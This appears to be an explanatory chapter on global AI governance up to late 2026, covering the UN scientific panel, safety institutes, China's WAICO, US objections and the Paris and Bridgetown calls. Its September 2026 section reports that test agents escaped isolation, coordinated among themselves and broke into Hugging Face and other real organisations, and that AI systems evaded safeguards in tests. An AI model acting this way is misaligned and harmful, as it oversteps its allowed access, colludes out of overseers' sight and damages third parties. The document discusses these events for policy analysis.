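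In the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (*治理人工智能，助力造福人类*, 2024), the advisers proposed a panel of scientists, a regular dialogue between governments, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not recommend an agency with inspectors. Some people they consulted expected AI to bring abundance and others feared extinction, and the advisers did not claim to know which was more likely. The tasks they considered most pressing, such as agreeing on the evidence and bringing excluded countries into the discussion, could begin without an agency. They added that governments might need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

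This order makes sense if the warnings come early. But the IAEA opened more than three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it, so governments that wait for proof of serious danger may get an agency long after they need one.

The UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025) set the terms for the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and summarise the evidence annually. Governments instructed the panel to leave out military AI and to inform policy without prescribing it.

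The panel cannot make a company hand over data. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere directly, but scientists who want to study an unreleased AI model need its developer's permission. If a developer refuses to share the results of a test for dangerous abilities, the panel can only report that they are missing.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN member. Its chairs summarise the discussion, and it cannot adopt binding rules. The first was in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel's first report was due. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never before joined a discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. The Dialogue has therefore partly remedied the exclusion that the advisers complained about in 2024, though it gives those countries only a place in the discussion.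 Berliner Zeitung reports that the panel has also produced a paper on the value of testing models in local languages.

### Institutes that test models

Britain and the United States set up national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. The institutes held their first joint meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, although some Chinese experts attended part of the meeting.

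An institute's scientists might test whether a model helps people break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, then tell the developer what they found. The network lets institutes compare their methods. If the Japanese institute found that a model refused 90 per cent of dangerous requests and the Canadian institute found that it refused 60 per cent, the model might behave differently in Japanese, or the teams might have written their requests differently. They could find out only by running the same test.

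The network cannot compel a company to submit a model or delay its release. Any such power would have to come from a member's national law, and institutes have mostly relied on companies to cooperate. The members' interests have also shifted. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

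China has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, though they expect domestic obstacles and international tensions to limit it. Such an association gives foreign scientists someone to talk to but no access to Chinese models, and the network gives Chinese scientists no right of access to American ones.

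### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, China proposed an organisation of its own and released an action plan, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes AI as an international public good. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

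The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Cameroon. No G7 or European Union member signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. India did not join either, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026).

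Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined within weeks, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (9 November 2026).

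It was unclear in early December whether the agreement had taken effect. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives the date as 26 November, but the Russian decree accepting the agreement took effect that day, so the date may be the decree's rather than the agreement's.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It does not belong to the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing. Клерк.ру lists its tasks as helping countries exchange experience and technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and teaching, and use AI in industry and medicine. None of these tasks would let WAICO inspect data centres, license developers or judge disputes. Its leadership and governance were still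 unsettled when SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) described its launch, so it is unclear how much control China will have beyond hosting the headquarters.

The Business Times argues that WAICO can influence how the world uses AI without formal authority. For example, a health ministry might accept free training on a Chinese model, then write its records software and safety checks to suit that model. The ministry would be following Chinese standards without having been ordered to, and changing supplier five years later would be expensive because it would have to retrain staff and rewrite software.

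People disagree about whether poorer members should worry about this. Hao, in an interview for Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, expects closer economic and technological links with China, and compares AI cooperation to a new phase of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, says China's concern about the digital divide is genuine and considers it far-fetched to see technical help as a way to impose values. Both could be right, since a country can come to depend on a supplier because its help is good. Members could protect themselves by insisting on software that works with models from several countries.

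### The American refusal

Under President Trump, the United States has rejected global governance of AI and has also had doubts about softer commitments. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, India, France and Germany, signed a declaration on AI. The United States and Britain did not, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the summit that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if governments stopped inventors from taking risks. He also objected to ideological interference that might restrict free speech, and said his government wanted the United States to keep its lead. Britain said it declined because the text was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

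In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. In New Delhi the following February, he argued that AI could not bring a better future under bureaucracies and central control. That month the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

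The American case is strongest against a world licensing body. Most of the leading developers are American, so a delay would mostly hurt American companies. Governments with no AI industry could vote for strict rules and lose little themselves. Rivals on the licensing board might also slow an American model or learn its secrets. These objections apply much less to a panel that can only publish its view of the evidence.

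American officials have taken part in several milder arrangements. The American institute belongs to the testing network, the treasury secretary joined the Paris meeting of November 2026, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Barbados later that month. At home, Trump persuaded six technology companies to sign an accord in September 2026 on internal controls and outside auditors. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* calls the accord mainly self-regulation. Washington therefore seems willing to discuss AI safety with foreigners but not to give them authority over American companies.

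### What China wants

China supports international governance in principle. President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and he presented WAICO as an answer to the demands of poorer countries, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In Shanghai he called for fair global governance and said AI should be a cooperative effort rather than one country's alone. He also warned against defining national security too broadly and criticised export limits on advanced chips.

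A fair argument for this is that a country that cannot buy advanced chips has little reason to help enforce safety rules written by the countries that refuse to sell them. KBC quotes Guterres making a related point at the same conference: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." But China also has an interest in the argument, because American chip controls are aimed mainly at China.

Xi has called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI safe, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). But Chatham House says "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. A Norwegian minister and a Chinese one could both sign a promise to keep AI under human control and mean different things by it. A promise to let independent testers examine a model would reveal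 the difference sooner.

Chinese companies publish the weights of powerful AI models for anyone to download, which makes China's offer to poorer countries more attractive. But Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should keep that access. If Beijing restricts downloads for security reasons, it will be harder for it to object when Washington restricts chips for the same stated reason.

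### The incidents and calls of September 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Before these incidents, officials who worried about losing control of AI had mostly relied on forecasts and laboratory experiments. Afterwards they could ask practical questions, such as who should warn the victim and whether a government should be told before the press. During the UN's week of leaders'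 speeches that September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The incidents cannot explain all of that increase, since ChatGPT was also released between those years.

On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Among their reasons, the signatories said that AI systems had recently evaded safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified outsiders to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider founding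 a worldwide body that could write standards, make verification possible and call governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

This last request came closer to proposing an agency than anything the UN's advisers had recommended two years earlier, and Guterres welcomed it. But the institution would have less power than in most researchers' designs. It would call governments together when a model became able to do something dangerous, and they would decide what to do. The draft treaty on superintelligence would have banned the training run for such a model.

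The statement leaves the thresholds open, as Hindustan Times (2026) notes, so governments would have to choose them. If the trigger were success in at least half of a set of simulated computer break-ins, a model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time on average would be below the threshold. But in a test of 40 break-ins, it would reach half by luck about a third of the time. With 400 break-ins, this would happen about 2.5 per cent of the time. Longer tests cost more and take longer, and someone must also make sure that the company has submitted its best version of the model.

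Twenty-two leaders signed at first, including two from Finland and the president of the European Commission, so they represented 20 countries and the Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among those countries. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, 32 countries and the Commission had signed, according to Head Topics.

On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks. The Council could do more than any other part of the UN, because it can bind every member state without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. It used that power in 2004 to pass Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. But the briefing imposed no duties, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution that would.

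Those two countries announced their own dialogue on 25 and 26 September, after Trump and Xi met. The US government called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "China–U.S. AI Dialogue". It includes a channel for discussing AI incidents. If an AI agent running in a Chinese data centre attacked an American power company, American officials could ask whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack or a company had lost control of a test. A quick answer could prevent retaliation, though the Americans would have no way to check it. The two governments have not announced any right to inspect each other's companies, and no third country takes part.

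### The Paris call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 people, some by video. They included leaders or representatives of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, as well as the US treasury secretary and managers from seven AI companies. The meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

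The resulting Paris call, unlike the September statement, has companies among its signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in a way to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including harm in another country. Such rules could eventually help a government in Mottley's position, with a hacked bank and a developer abroad.

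Governments, developers and researchers also agreed to work on a common method of evaluating models, using the existing network of institutes. The tests would cover cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Non-sensitive results would go into a public collection in a standard format. The collection may be the most useful part of the agreement, because outsiders could see which companies had never submitted a result. It would show less about the most dangerous abilities, since results about those are the most likely to be secret.

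Macron wrote that he had "secured commitments from everyone" (NDTV, *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026), but the French announcement set no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The participants also did not fully embrace a common system. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the British institute's expertise and planned to raise AI during his country's G20 presidency in 2027.

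### The Bridgetown summit and the next Secretary-General

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres and Mottley hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. They did not plan to negotiate an agreement. At the end they called on governments to develop, within the next year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do these things alone.

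Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, described the framework as a structure on which each country could build its own safety system. It would not be a treaty or a regulation. According to WAM, Guterres wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms so that a warning issued in one country would make sense in another.

Many countries have few resources to build such a system. Gill cited figures from the World Development Report 2026 showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no team to investigate incidents, and a common reporting form will not help them do so.

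Mottley said that when a government buys an AI system, the ability to switch it off should be a condition of the sale. Such a switch could stop an online service, but not a hacker abroad who was using another copy of the same model.

The table compares the texts of 2026.

| Text | What it asks or provides | Who signed | Notable absences | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO agreement, 16 July | Joint research, training and exchange of technology | 29 countries on 16 July, 38 by November | India, and every G7 and EU country at the July signing | On states that ratify, once in force |
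| Finnish–Norwegian call, 21 September | Tests before release, shared incident reports, a possible UN institution | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, 32 and the Commission by the eve of Bridgetown | United States, China, Britain and France at launch | No |
| US–China dialogue, 25–26 September | Talks and a channel for incidents | United States and China | All other countries | Not a treaty |
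| Paris call, 9 November | Common evaluations, incident warnings, ways to shut models down | 17 countries and 10 developers by the eve of Bridgetown; 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by Macron's count on 23 November | China not listed as attending; unclear whether the United States signed | No |
| Bridgetown call, 23 November | A risk framework within a year | Issued by the hosts, with no list of signatories | No known commitment from the United States or China | No |

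Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so he will not be in office to pursue the framework. He said he would urge his successor to give special attention to the control of AI. By 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. In its tenth informal vote, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had the most support, with 11 members in favour and four against, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Two of the four were permanent members, and either could veto her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, including one permanent member.

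Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, trailed with seven votes in favour and eight against. One candidate had called for regulating AI similarly to nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A Secretary-General can convene talks and propose an institution, but governments would still have to create it. The United States and China can also veto the appointment, so a candidate would take a risk by promising to restrain their AI programmes.

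### The critics' case

Critics can point to the absence of major powers, since the countries that signed the September statement are home to few of the companies it was meant to control. Even Gill, who helped organise the Bridgetown summit, has pointed out with Renata Dwan that neither the United States nor China supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety, according to Berliner Zeitung. If American and Chinese companies do not have to admit testers, an institution founded by the other countries will have little to verify.

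Military AI is an even larger gap. The UN panel is not allowed to study it, and the Bridgetown discussions excluded it. Guterres again called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but shortly before the summit, governments negotiating on these weapons in Geneva had only extended their talks until 2028. A government could therefore promise civilian testers full access and still develop its most dangerous systems in military programs.

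The terms are also voluntary. A company that has promised to let outsiders test its models may delay when the results are bad. Hoffman's review of treaties somewhat supports this worry, since enforcement was the only design feature it linked to better results outside trade. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets countries exempt their national security work.

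Poorer countries had little part in writing the September statement's first list of demands. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries among the first 20, and none came from Latin America or the Caribbean. WAICO has many more poor members, but China chose its host city and proposed its agenda. Mottley complained that small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them. The UN has the widest membership, but so far it has offered these countries only a discussion and a panel, without a vote on any rule.

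Another objection is that no agency could police AI because control over it is already too scattered, with developers in several countries publishing powerful models whose copies nobody can recall. This is a good reason to test such models before release, but the objection is weaker for the largest new models, which a few companies still train in a few large data centres.

### Starting without the largest powers

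Supporters reply that a coalition can begin without the United States or China. Its members could report incidents in the same format, share testers and refuse to buy models that have not been independently examined. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris call to gain market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Mottley's condition of sale rests on the same idea, which foreign regulators already apply to unsafe airlines.

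A coalition would help small countries most. Suppose a developer earns $1 million a year in profit in Barbados, and the tests and controls Barbados wants would cost the developer $50 million a year. The developer would leave the market. If 32 countries where it earns a total of $800 million in profit asked for the same tests, it would probably comply, and it could use the results in all of them. The countries would have to agree on one set of tests, or the costs would multiply.

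The coalition also has some influence over the supply of chips, because the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, signed the September statement. Cutting off supply to a country that refused inspection would be far more hostile than refusing to buy its software, and the United States could retaliate, including with tariffs. The coalition's members might well disagree about risking a trade war, even if they agree on testing.

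Conditions on market access would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were in an internal OpenAI test, not a product on sale. The coalition would have to set conditions on how a company runs its laboratories as well as on what it sells. Aviation regulators examine both a manufacturer's methods and the finished aircraft, but with the cooperation of the manufacturer's own government.

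The International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force each began with a limited membership, and the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to draw in other countries. These are the usual precedents for starting small, but the United States was a founder of all three. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a closer comparison, because the United States, China and Russia never joined it. Its members destroyed more than 55 million mines, so a treaty without the great powers can change what many countries do. But Finland, Estonia and Latvia left it around the beginning of 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had kept its mines. Leaders of all three countries signed the September statement on AI.

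A coalition therefore has a good chance of improving the tests on products that companies want to sell to its members. But its members would be much less likely to give up a powerful model of their own while a hostile neighbour kept one. Countries need not choose between WAICO and the coalition. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also signed the September statement. Countries in both groups could ask for the same tests on American and Chinese models, if each group will accept results from the other's laboratories.
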